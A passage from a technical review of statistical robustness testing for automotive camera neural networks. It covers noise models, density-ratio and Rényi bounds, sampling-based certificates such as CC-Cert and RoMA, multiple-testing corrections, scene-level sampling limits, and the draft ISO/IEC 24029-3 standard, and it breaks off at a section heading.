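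Zhao writes that the input distribution should reflect how the system is used, and that testers must work this out case by case. Wang and colleagues consider working it out often infeasible.

Noise in a real camera depends on the picture. Photons arrive at random times, so the noise grows with brightness, and the electronics add noise even in the dark. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, model the variance of a pixel with mean brightness $\mu$ as $a\mu + b$. Noise with a fixed variance omits the $a\mu$ term. The camera's processor then fills in the two colours that each sensor pixel doesn't record, which correlates the noise across the three colour values (*Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis*, 2022).

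Processing can also remove most of the noise. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimated the noise left in real images after processing and downsizing, and found a standard deviation of less than half the image's precision, presumably meaning less than half a brightness step. Uniform noise of up to 8 steps has a standard deviation of 4.6 steps, about ten times as much.

A camera's own processing can make its noise hard to measure. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed an evenly lit board with an iPhone and got smooth images, but photographs of textured scenes at the same settings were clearly noisy. They concluded that the phone smooths uniform areas and that its software has no way to turn this off. A car maker who calibrated a similar camera on a test card would underestimate the noise and probably $p$ as well. After careful calibration, their simulated noise closed 54 to 64% of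 the gap between the manufacturers' noise profiles and real noise, as measured by how well a noise-removal program performed.

Many problems with car cameras aren't pixel noise. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 factors, including lens scratches, dirt, ageing electronics, low light and distortion by the windscreen. They sort these into five groups and give each factor two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". Once impossible combinations are removed, each group has between 12 and 108, and combining the groups would give about 81 million. The list has no probabilities, which an input model would need, and it leaves out reflections that create ghost objects.

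An earlier simulation study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), found that camera failures had a relevant effect on every object detector it tested, and that no detector was significantly more robust than the others.

Most of these disturbances lie outside the usual input region. If a windscreen shifts part of the picture by one pixel, the pixel values along a sharp edge can change by 100 steps or more. Such an image has zero probability under a model that allows changes of at most 8 steps, so sampling from that model would never produce it.

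### The density ratio

A simple inequality limits the damage when the assumed distribution is only slightly wrong. Let $q(x)$ be the assumed density and $r(x)$ the real one, and suppose that $r(x)$ is never more than $c$ times $q(x)$. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,r(x)\,dx \;\le\; c\int \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,q(x)\,dx = c\,p.$$

The tester can multiply an upper confidence bound by $c$ and keep the same confidence level. For the 10,000 clean copies of the pedestrian photograph, the bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.003 if $c$ is 10.

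With thousands of pixel values, however, $c$ is usually enormous. Suppose the real noise is also uniform, but its limit is 1% smaller than assumed in each of 3,072 pixel values. The real noise then fills a slightly smaller cube, where its density is higher by a factor of

$$c = \left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{3072} \approx 2.6\times 10^{13}.$$

To show that $p$ is below 0.001 under the real distribution, the tester would have to show that it is below $3.9 \times 10^{-17}$ under the assumed one. Plain sampling would take about 240,000 years to show this at 10,000 images a second.

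If the real limit is 1% larger than assumed, no finite $c$ exists, because the assumed model gives some real images a density of zero. This is true of nearly all real images, since only about one noisy copy in 19 trillion would have every pixel value within the assumed limit.

For most networks, a 1% change in noise would hardly matter. For example, if the score is linear and its mean is 4.75 standard deviations below zero, increasing the noise by 1% raises $p$ from $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$. The inequality is much weaker because it has to hold for every network, including one that fails almost everywhere in the smaller cube and never outside it.

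A less extreme approach averages the density ratio instead of using its largest value. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive bounds of this type that don't depend on how the tester estimated $p$. The simplest version follows from Hölder's inequality. For any $a > 1$,

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \Big(E_q\big[(r/q)^a\big]\Big)^{1/a}\, p^{\,(a-1)/a}.$$

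Suppose the assumed noise is Gaussian and the assumed $p$ is $10^{-6}$, but the real standard deviation is 1% larger in all 3,072 pixel values. The best choice of $a$ then limits the real $p$ to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas the plain inequality gives no limit. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the bound from the best $a$ also exceeds 1 and is useless.

### Noise that moves together

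Assuming that pixel values vary independently can cause much larger errors. In the earlier linear example, all 3,072 pixel values had the same weight and the score was ten standard deviations below zero, and independent uniform noise gave a $p$ below $10^{-23}$.

If the camera's processing gives the three colour values of each pixel identical noise, their effects on the score add up instead of partly cancelling. The standard deviation of the score then grows by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, and $p$ rises to about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If all the pixel values move up and down together, as they roughly do when the exposure changes, $p$ is 45%. Each pixel value on its own has the same uniform distribution in all three cases, so a tester who checked the noise one value at a time would find no difference.

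### Rotation, brightness and blur

One response is to sample realistic changes to the camera's view, such as a small rotation. These changes take only a few random numbers to describe, so the density ratio becomes useful again. Suppose the tester assumes that the camera's tilt is uniform between −10 and 10 degrees, while the real tilt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. Then $c$ is only 8, and a bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.0024.

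PRoA samples changes of this kind, as does *CC-Cert*, which tries to get much smaller bounds from a few thousand copies. It uses the same criterion as PRoA: the label is safe as long as $Z$, the largest change in any class probability, stays below $d$, half the gap between the top two classes. For any $t > 0$, the Chernoff–Cramér bound gives

$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{E\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}}.$$

The tester doesn't know the average on the right, so the algorithm estimates it:

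1. Draw 200 randomly changed copies and calculate the average of $e^{tZ}$.
2. Compute the bound for 500 values of $t$ and keep the smallest.
3. Repeat this 30 times with fresh copies, take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9.

The method needs 6,000 changed copies per picture, with a reported running time of 1 to 33 minutes per picture on CIFAR-10. The next table gives results for an ordinary classifier that labels 91% of clean pictures correctly. The first column of figures gives the share of 500 pictures that kept the correct label at every setting in a grid, with 20 settings for each type of change. The other two give the share that received a certificate.

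| Change | Correct at every grid setting | Certified $p < 10^{-4}$ | Certified $p < 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Rotation, up to 10 degrees | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Shift, up to 20% of the width | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| Rotation and brightness | 22.6% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
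| Contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on altered images raised the share certified under blur from 11.0% to 57.2%, but lowered the share certified under rotation at $10^{-10}$ from 64.6% to 57.4%.

A certificate of $10^{-10}$ from 6,000 copies must rest on an assumption. Here it is that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean. If $C$ is the ratio of the two, the probability that the reported bound is too low is less than

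$$\left(\frac{1}{1+200\,(1-0.9)^2/C^2}\right)^{30},$$

which is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ for $C = 1$.

Rare failures violate this assumption. Suppose $d$ is 0.45 and $Z$ is 0.05 for all but one copy in 10,000, which has a $Z$ of 0.9 and loses its label. In 55% of tests, none of the 6,000 copies fails. Every sampled $Z$ is then 0.05, and the algorithm's bound shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, although $p$ is 0.0001. For large $t$, the true value of $C$ is about 100, and the formula allows the bound to be wrong 99% of the time. The tester can't discover this from samples that contain no failure. For the same 6,000 copies, the exact no-failure rule supports only $p < 0.0005$ at 95% confidence.

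The published results may include such errors. For combined changes of scale and brightness, 10.4% of the colour pictures received a certificate of $10^{-10}$, but only 10.2% kept the correct label at every grid setting. For handwritten digits, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. If both percentages in each pair cover the same 500 pictures, a simple grid search found failures for at least three certified pictures across the two datasets.

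### Is artificial fog like real fog?

Sampling realistic changes only helps if the simulated versions resemble the real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on clear-weather photographs, then measured accuracy on artificially altered pictures and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

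Networks that did well on the 15 artificial changes also tended to do well in bad real-world conditions, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was high for snow (0.87) but low for fog (0.35) and between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes (0.27). Performance on artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than performance on artificial fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but a safety claim needs more than a ranking. Networks can rank in the same order under two conditions and still fail at very different rates, so a tester can't carry over a value of $p$ from artificial snow to real snow, even though the correlation for snow is 0.87.

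### Searching for the worst noise

Another response is to admit that the distribution is unknown and report the result for the worst one in a stated family. Wang and colleagues call this non-parametric probabilistic robustness. For a family $\mathcal Q$ of distributions inside the input region, the corresponding violation probability is

$$p_{\mathcal Q} = \sup_{q \in \mathcal Q} P_{X\sim q}\big(s(X)\ge 0\big).$$

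The highest failure probability over the family, $p_{\mathcal Q}$, is at least as high as $p$ for any single distribution in the family. It can't exceed the worst-case result, which is 1 if the region contains a bad input and 0 if it doesn't. The density-ratio inequality also fits this definition. If the family contains every density that is at most $c$ times $q$, then $p_{\mathcal Q}$ is the smaller of $cp$ and 1.

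Wang and colleagues search a family of Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of bell curves. In their main experiment, a small network takes features of the picture and its correct label and returns the settings of a seven-component mixture. The method draws a small noise pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and squeezes it to fit the noise limit. They train the small network to produce noise that brings the classifier closer to an error, then count failures on separate test pictures.

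With a limit of 16 brightness steps, the share of correct labels that survived fell in every case. Each cell gives the share under uniform noise, followed by the share under the learned noise:

| Pictures | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% → 76.3% | 94.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 74.5% | 96.3% → 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5% → 58.7% | 86.8% → 58.9% | 83.5% → 52.1% | 88.2% → 58.9% |
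| TinyImageNet | 95.2% → 53.2% | 95.2% → 64.5% | 95.7% → 59.0% | 96.2% → 59.9% |

For ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, the violation probability rose from 4.8% to 46.8%. The choice of noise also changed which network looked best. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept the most labels under uniform noise, but ResNet-50 led by more than ten percentage points under the learned noise. The smooth enlargement makes neighbouring pixels vary together, which probably partly explains why the learned noise does so much more harm than independent noise.

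### What the learned family leaves out

The search doesn't find the worst distribution even in its own family. Noise that can adapt to each picture should do at least as much harm as noise that ignores the picture, because the small network could learn to ignore it too. Wang and colleagues prove this in general, but in their experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the adaptive noise did less harm. 84.2% of labels survived it, compared with 73.3% for noise that ignored the picture. The search for adaptive noise must therefore have stopped well short of the worst case.

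The smooth enlargement also restricts which noise the family includes. When Wang and colleagues searched directly over pixel values, with noise that depended on the correct label, only 36.9% of labels were preserved, compared with 64.9% for the smooth version. They left the direct search out of their main experiments because it was slow and unstable. A figure from the learned family is therefore higher than $p$ under simple noise, but it isn't an upper bound on $p$ for all noise within the limit.

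The family also excludes everything outside the noise limit. Wang and colleagues tested 21 networks with mild motion blur, which can change pixel values by much more than 16 steps. In 16 of the networks, including all nine that the team had trained on attacked pictures, fewer labels survived under blur than under the supposedly conservative learned noise. For ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, 33.8% survived under blur and 53.2% under the noise.

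A wider family could include blur, but it would be less useful, because as the family grows, $p_{\mathcal Q}$ approaches 1 for any network that an attack can fool, which includes nearly every ordinary image classifier. The assessor still needs evidence from real cameras to decide which distributions belong in the family. The family also doesn't specify how often each kind of noise occurs on the road, so $p_{\mathcal Q}$ is not an estimate of a failure rate.

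### Training that makes the noise model matter less

Zhang and colleagues measured worst-case and probabilistic robustness on the same networks, and their results suggest that training can make $p$ less sensitive to the input model. The table shows the violation probability of four ResNet-18 networks for noise of up to 0.12, about four times the limit that the attack training used:

| Training | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
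|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 69% | 70% |
| On pictures with uniform noise | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| On pictures with Gaussian noise | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| On attacked pictures | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Replacing uniform noise with Gaussian noise raises $p$ by 16 percentage points for the ordinary network, but by only 3 for the network trained on attacks. Networks trained with each of the six attack-based methods kept between 93% and 95% of labels under uniform noise of up to 0.12.

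Training on random noise barely helps against attacks, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at such noise.

A network that is more robust to random noise can be less robust to attacks. One hybrid method trains on the attacked picture with the widest surrounding area of failures, rather than the one with the largest error. Its network kept 95.5% of labels under uniform noise of up to 0.12, more than any of the six attack-based methods. Under the strongest attacks, however, its accuracy was 44.0%, compared with up to 49.1% for the others.

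These violation probabilities also leave out the clean accuracy lost through attack training. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of labels that the noise leaves unchanged gives the share of noisy pictures labelled correctly. With uniform noise of up to 0.03, this is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the one trained on attacks. With noise of up to 0.08, the figures are 72.3% and 82.1%. An engineer choosing between the two networks would first have to know how strong the noise in the car is.

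## How do results at many inputs combine into one claim?

Testers usually average a violation probability over thousands of test pictures, as in PRBench, but a car will meet pictures that nobody has tested, and an estimate around one photograph gives no information about the next. Suppose the tester has 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, each from a different scene, meaning one independently collected driving situation. The tester could use them to support quite different claims:

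- **The tested photographs:** $p$ is below 0.001 for each of these 1,000.
- **The average:** if someone picks a scene at random and adds random noise, the network fails with a probability below 0.001.
- **Unseen scenes:** $p$ is below 0.001 in at least 99.7% of the scenes the car will meet.

### A thousand tests at once

At 95% confidence, up to 50 of 1,000 bounds may be wrong on average. Suppose $p$ is exactly 0.001 around each of 1,000 photographs, and the tester certifies that $p$ is below 0.001 wherever all 2,995 noisy copies pass. The tester will certify about 50 photographs, all of them falsely.

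As with several versions of one network, the usual remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The chance that even one of the 1,000 bounds is wrong is then at most 5%. Each photograph now needs

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{0.001} \approx 9{,}900$$

draws without a failure, about 3.3 times as many as before. For a million photographs the factor would be 5.6. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the correction stays valid when the tests depend on each other, so the tester may reuse the same 9,900 noise patterns for every photograph.

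*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) compares the Bonferroni correction with Holm's method for networks that label every pixel of a picture. Holm's method tests the strongest result at $\alpha/1000$, the next strongest at $\alpha/999$, and so on until a result fails its test. It never certifies fewer photographs than Bonferroni, but it has no advantage if all the photographs pass the same test without a failure, because their results are equally strong.

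Suppose the tester decides in advance to accept the network only if no copy of any photograph fails. If the network passes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.001 for all 1,000 photographs. This claim needs no correction, because even one photograph with a $p$ of 0.001 or more would make the network fail the test at least 95% of the time. But all 2.995 million draws must pass, so a network needs an average $p$ of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for an even chance of being accepted.

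A tester can also accept that some certificates are false and put an upper bound on their number. Cohen and colleagues proved a formula for this for smoothed classifiers, and their argument works for any certificate with a known error rate, provided each photograph gets fresh noise. If 900 of 1,000 photographs receive a certificate with $\alpha$ = 5%, the formula gives 95% confidence that at least 87.6% of the photographs meet the criterion. With $\alpha$ = 0.1%, which takes 2.3 times as many draws, this lower bound rises to 89.6%.

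None of these methods covers a photograph outside the set. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a network's labels change when a compiler translates the network into faster code for a particular processor, as happens before it runs in a car. At a threshold of 0.001, the sequential test accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected four and reached no verdict on 19. Each verdict holds for random noise around one input, so the 97% acceptance rate describes the inputs the researchers chose and does not guarantee the result for a new one.

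### A billion runs on a thousand scenes

Suppose the tester now draws a million noisy copies of each of the 1,000 photographs, and the network makes no mistake in the billion runs. This is strong evidence about the tested photographs. At 95% confidence, $p$ is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for every photograph, and the average $p$ across them is below $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

But suppose the network fails on every noisy copy in 0.2% of scenes, perhaps those where the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, and never fails elsewhere. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen scenes include none of these is $0.998^{1000}$, or 13.5%. In that case the network passes all billion runs, although it will miss one pedestrian in 500 on the road.

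The tester can apply the zero-failure rule to scenes instead of noisy copies. If none of 1,000 scenes fails, the tester can rule out only that more than about 0.3% of scenes fail, no matter how many noisy copies of each photograph the network has processed.

The same limit applies to the average. Let $p(S)$ be the violation probability in a random scene $S$, and let $\bar p$ be its average over all scenes the car could meet. With $m$ scenes and $M$ copies of each, the probability of a test without failures is

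$$\Big(E\big[(1-p(S))^M\big]\Big)^m \;\le\; (1-\bar p)^m,$$

because $(1-p)^M$ is never larger than $1-p$. The upper confidence bound on $\bar p$ is therefore $1-\alpha^{1/m}$, which doesn't contain $M$. It can't be improved without further assumptions, since the two sides are equal for a network that either always fails or never fails in each scene. The following table gives the 95% bounds after a test without failures:

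| Scenes | Copies per scene | Total runs | $p$ in every tested scene | Average $p$, tested scenes | Average $p$, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.000003 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.003 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.000003 |
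| 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion | 0.95 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

In the third row, the bound for all scenes is a million times weaker than the bound for the tested scenes. A thousand runs, one per scene, would have given the same bound of 0.003 for all scenes.

Real networks are less extreme, and extra copies help a little. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two noisy copies of the same scene. For estimating $\bar p$, $mM$ runs are then worth only

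$$\frac{mM}{1+(M-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r$ = 0.01, a billion runs on 1,000 scenes are worth about 100,000 independent runs, and 100 copies per scene already give half of that.

This also makes the Bonferroni correction less useful. Suppose the tester draws 2,995 copies of each photograph without the correction, and all 1,000 photographs pass. A scene with a $p$ of 0.001 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the tester can put an upper limit of 0.315% on the share of such scenes. The correction takes 3.3 times as much computation and lowers this limit by only 0.016 percentage points, to 0.299%. Using the extra computation to test 3.3 times as many scenes would lower it to below 0.1%.

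If some photographs fail, the exact bound for a few failures applies in the same way. Three failing scenes out of 1,000 give a limit of about 0.8%. A formula in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for this step. If $s$ of $m$ examples have a certificate that the model gives the right result with probability at least $1-\phi$, then with confidence $1-\psi$ the probability of a right result on a new, randomly disturbed example is at least

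$$(1-\phi)\left(\frac{s}{m}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right).$$

At a given confidence level, the square-root margin depends only on the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, all certified, this margin is 4.3% at 95% confidence, 14 times the 0.3% from the exact rule.

### Scenes from the same drive

These bounds assume that the tester drew the scenes independently from the operational design domain. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 1,000 frames in 33 seconds, but they show the same street, light and weather, and often the same pedestrian. If 1,000 frames come from ten drives, and the network either handles every frame of a drive or fails on all of them, the tester has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of failing drives is then 26%. Most data fall between these two extremes, and the cautious choice is to count drives.

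Scenes that the developer used in training can't support a claim about future inputs. Large networks usually label nearly all their training pictures correctly, yet the ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench mislabelled about 5% of new ones even without noise. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) therefore require that the pictures used to support a guarantee for future inputs be kept out of training.

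Results on a small set of pictures can also fail to carry over to another set. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. They used a formal verifier to count the pictures on which each network was provably robust. On handwritten digits, all ten networks were about 99.5% accurate, but the share of provably robust pictures averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

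Le and Cao split their 100 test pictures into two halves to see whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For digits, the correlation was about 0.96 or higher. For pictures of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.31, so a developer who chose the best network on one half could easily have chosen a mediocre one for the other. The small sample of 50 pictures per half probably explains part of the weak correlation.

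### Fitting a normal curve

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, tried to estimate small violation probabilities from few draws by assuming a shape for the distribution of the network's outputs. For each picture, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each.
2. Use a standard statistical test (Anderson–Darling) to check whether these values are compatible with a normal distribution.
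3. If they aren't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value $x$ by $(x^\lambda-1)/\lambda$ with a suitable $\lambda$, and test again.
4. If the second test also fails, return no result. Otherwise, fit a normal curve and calculate how much of it lies above a threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

Levy and Katz don't count a wrong label with less than 60% confidence as a failure, because they expect the system to warn its operator in such cases. In one example, the highest wrong-label confidence averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The 0.6 threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a violation probability of about 4%.

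One study tested a VGG16 network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of the images had normally distributed values. After it, the method returned a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. Violation probabilities ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, so an average over all classes can understate the probability for some of them.

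The normal curve fits reasonably well where there are data, but a claim about rare failures depends on its far tail. For a violation probability of $10^{-9}$, the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average, and 1,000 draws rarely include anything beyond about 3.3 standard deviations. Even if the values are exactly normal, random error in the estimated average and standard deviation makes the estimated probability uncertain by a factor of about five in each direction.

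The larger risk, which CC-Cert shares, is that the sample contains none of the rare failures. If one noisy copy in 10,000 fails for a reason unrelated to the usual variation, about 90% of tests with 1,000 copies will contain no such failure. In those tests, if the other copies follow a normal curve with the threshold six standard deviations away, the method gives a $p$ of about $10^{-9}$, although the true value is $10^{-4}$. Passing the normality test means only that the 1,000 copies gave no strong evidence against a normal curve.

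In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method from single pictures to whole classes. The tool samples 100 pictures of a class, runs RoMA on those the network labels correctly, and averages the results. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that, for every class, the chance of the average being off by more than five percentage points was below 0.16%.

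That calculation depends on an assumption about untested pictures. Hoeffding's inequality requires the range within which each picture's score can lie. A probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but with that range and 100 pictures the inequality gives a useless limit of more than 100%. Levy and colleagues instead set the range to five standard deviations of the observed scores on either side, which assumes that no picture in the class scores far worse than those in the sample. The high score for aeroplanes also comes from a narrow sample, since all the pictures showed one type, the Airbus A320-200.

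*Bounding the Black Box* proposes gRoMA for certifying the camera network of an automatic emergency brake, with a target of $10^{-9}$. It reports no test results for such a camera, but cites a comparison in which RoMA's estimates for small networks were within 1% of the exact values. In another, on text with random typing errors, the estimates were off by up to 0.17 percentage points. These comparisons show that the method works for common failures, but an error of 0.17 points is more than a million times the target.

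The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many independent photographs are needed. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, with scores between 0 and 1, the answer is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion. Using the normal curve reduces the number of noisy copies per photograph, but not the number of photographs. The proposal includes the caveat that sampling could miss a narrow region of failures and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

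### Using the network's own confidence

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee that covers pictures not yet seen. They measure a picture's robustness, which is its distance to the nearest picture that gets a different label, instead of $p$. The guarantee is of the form "among pictures that the network labels with a confidence of at least $\kappa$, fewer than 1% have a robustness below $\rho$."

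To get it, they draw enough pictures that, with high probability, at least one falls into every group of the form "confidence at least $\kappa$, robustness below $\rho$" that makes up a share $\epsilon$ or more of all pictures. Such a sample is called an $\epsilon$-net. If the sample contains no picture from a certain group, the group's share must be below $\epsilon$. Dividing by $p_{\min}$, a lower limit on the share of pictures with confidence of at least $\kappa$, gives

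$$P\big(\text{robustness} < \rho \,\big|\, \text{confidence} \ge \kappa\big) < \frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

This holds for all values of $\rho$ and all eligible values of $\kappa$ at once. For a new picture, the user can look up the distance that corresponds to the network's confidence.

The number of pictures needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. For $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, $p_{\min}$ = 0.01 and 99% confidence, it is 989,534, which gives the 1% guarantee in the example. Testing a single pair of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ at the same $\epsilon$ would take about 53,000 pictures with no failures, so covering all pairs takes about 19 times as many.

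Blohm and colleagues measured robustness with either an attack, which can overestimate the distance to the nearest failure by missing a closer one, or a sound verifier, which can only underestimate it. The verifier is slower, so with it they used 31,635 pictures and a weaker guarantee of 5%. They ran 230 experiments on 40 networks and checked each guarantee against 10,000 separate test pictures. The guarantee held in 211 experiments. Average run times ranged from 12 seconds to about five hours, depending on the network and the method.

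However, the theorem requires independent pictures from the true distribution, and the experiments used noisy copies. For CIFAR-10, Blohm and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and added noise to them to produce the 989,534 samples, so each picture appeared about 99 times. The guarantee therefore covers only noisy copies of those 10,000 pictures. With 10,000 independent pictures and the same $p_{\min}$, their formula gives a limit of about 72% instead of 1%.

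They do give a version for a sample from a slightly wrong distribution. If no event's probability differs by more than $\Lambda$ between the two distributions, the limit becomes $(\epsilon+\Lambda)/(p_{\min}-\Lambda)$. With $\Lambda$ = 0.001, the limit rises from 1% to 12%, and at 0.01 the formula gives no limit. The real $\Lambda$ is probably close to 1, because a new photograph almost never differs by only a little noise from any of 10,000 existing ones.

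The successful checks on separate test pictures are therefore better evidence that the guarantees carry over. Five of the six runs in which a small digit network failed to meet its guarantee used the same split of the data, so the choice of pictures seems to have mattered more than the random noise.

### Approving inputs as they arrive

Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a guarantee for future inputs that also covers attacks within a fixed distance. Randomized smoothing needs about 2,000 runs of the network to certify the label of one picture. They instead approve a picture if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run randomized smoothing on 200 to 500 held-out pictures and choose a value at which this check rarely approves a picture that smoothing doesn't certify.

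On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images at the smallest non-zero attack distance. The quick check approved 56.1%, using 51 runs per image, including those needed for the label. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label, and the estimated rate here was 2.3%.

The number of held-out pictures limits this method too. The calculation adds one imaginary failure to those observed, to allow for the next picture, so with $n$ pictures no setting can guarantee an error rate below $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.2% for 500 pictures. Protection against attacks requires a stricter calibration target. At an attack distance of 0.75, the target drops from 5% to about 0.08%, which would take about 1,200 pictures. The quick check has no reported result at that distance. A version that draws thousands of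 noisy copies of each held-out picture avoids the stricter target and certified some pictures at 0.75.

The 5% guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out pictures, so a particular network can exceed it, and one had an error rate of 5.8%. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher for rare classes. A car maker's network could meet the 5% target while making most of its errors on wheelchair users.

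### Averaging over pictures and noise

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose a single number for a whole network, the probability that it correctly labels a random noisy copy of a random picture. They call this Tower robustness, after a rule for averaging averages. Unlike most results in this field, it also counts pictures that the network gets wrong without noise.

They calculate limits for it in two stages. An exact binomial test decides for each picture whether its violation probability is at most $\kappa$, with an error rate of $\alpha$. If the tests certify a share $A$ of the pictures, Tower robustness is at least

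$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{A-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

With Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both settings, even a network that passes on every picture gets a lower limit of only 73.6%. This is partly due to a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be $1-\alpha$, which would give 90%. The published limit is still valid but looser than necessary. Smaller settings also raise the limit. The best of six networks on CIFAR-10 reached just over 90.6%, and the second best slightly more than 80%.

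The formula uses the share $A$ among the test pictures as the share among all pictures. This ignores a margin of error of about half a percentage point with 10,000 test pictures, but the margin would be about five points with 100 scenes.

A simpler test would measure the same quantity. The tester can draw one noisy copy of each of 10,000 independent pictures, count how many the network labels correctly and calculate an exact binomial interval, which accounts for both the choice of pictures and the noise. This takes 10,000 runs and does not require $\kappa$ or $\alpha$ for individual pictures.

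But two very different networks can have the same average violation probability, say 0.001. One mislabels one in 1,000 noisy copies of every scene. The other mislabels every copy of one scene in 1,000 and labels the rest correctly. If the noise is fresh in every frame, the first network occasionally misses a pedestrian for a single frame, and the tracking software can fill the gap from neighbouring frames. The second misses a particular pedestrian in every frame. To tell the networks apart, the tester needs several noisy copies of each scene, and enough scenes to include one of the bad ones.

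## What do the standards ask of statistical robustness evidence?

A bound on the failure rate near one photograph, an average failure rate over all scenes and a limit on the share of bad scenes can all be valid claims, and a car maker needs to know which an assessor will accept. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manufacturers who follow these standards must justify their thresholds but choose nearly all of the numbers themselves.

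### The draft on statistical methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods, and Part 2 covers formal verification. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it in December 2025 as DIS 24029-3, warning that the text may change. The ISO/IEC project page lists the draft at "close of voting", and the listing from Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

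The draft requires the developer to specify the disturbances that the network must withstand, set thresholds and justify them in writing. Testers must then check each part of the intended domain against its own threshold, applying each disturbance alone where possible and in meaningful combinations. After release, the developer must regularly collect new data and repeat the tests with the same thresholds.

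ISO documents mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Several points that matter greatly for a sampled estimate are only recommendations. One is to describe how strong and how variable each disturbance is, which comes closest to stating an input model. Another is to keep the test data independent of the training data. A third is to check that the thresholds still hold after the network moves to hardware with different arithmetic.

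A developer who sets no threshold at the start may set one during design, after measuring the network's baseline performance. An assessor should then ask whether the threshold is based on the risk or only on what the network achieved.

### A critical probability without a confidence level

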